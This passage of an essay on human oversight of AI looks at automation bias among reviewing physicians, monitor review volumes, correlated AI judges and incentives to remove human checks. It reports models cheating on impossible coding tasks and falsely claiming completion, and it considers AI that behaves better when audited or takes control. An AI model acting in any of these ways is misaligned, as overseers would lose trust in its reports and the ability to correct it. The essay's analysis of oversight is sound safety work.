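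These numbers are small, and harder questions may have made the sources look more convincing and the physicians less sure. Still, the physicians looked at the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, and it often seemed to confirm the mistake. The evidence was not an independent check, because the model had chosen it.

The cardiologists who supervised the AMIE model were better at catching its mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* also reports that the model corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination, but this helps only a reviewer who already suspects a mistake.

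### Which lessons carry over?

The volume problem is already more extreme with AI agents than it was with Lavender. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50. Spending ten minutes on every flagged transcript would take about 420 full-time staff.

Some checks have to be automatic because the systems act so quickly, as in trading. But a pre-trade limit compares an order with a fixed number, while an AI that checks another AI has to make a judgement and may have the same blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because they made many of the same errors. If each judge missed one error in five, nine independent judges would all miss the same error about once in two million times,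 compared with once in 25 for two independent judges.

Companies also have an incentive to review less. Anthropic says business users who replaced permission requests with its automatic check completed about 25% more code changes. More productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the automatic check, but a manager who believes the figure has a reason to remove human checks whether or not the replacement is safer.

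Weak correction could be an even bigger problem with more capable AI. Other trading firms could learn from Knight's loss that their own controls might fail. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely release an AI to find out whether their tests missed dangerous aims. If the AI took control, people might not be able to use what they had learned.

Other lessons may not carry over to more capable AI, because people set the harmful goals in the cases described so far. Commanders chose how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill, and NaviHealth's managers chose the target for length of stay. Changing those rules could have prevented much of the harm. If a more capable AI had aims of its own, changing an organization's rules might not be enough to prevent harm.

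Planted errors and random audits also work best on software that can't tell when someone is testing it. Lavender had no way to behave better for an auditor, but a more capable AI might. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the first half of 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, and need records that the agent can't alter. These figures aren't evidence that either model wanted to take control.
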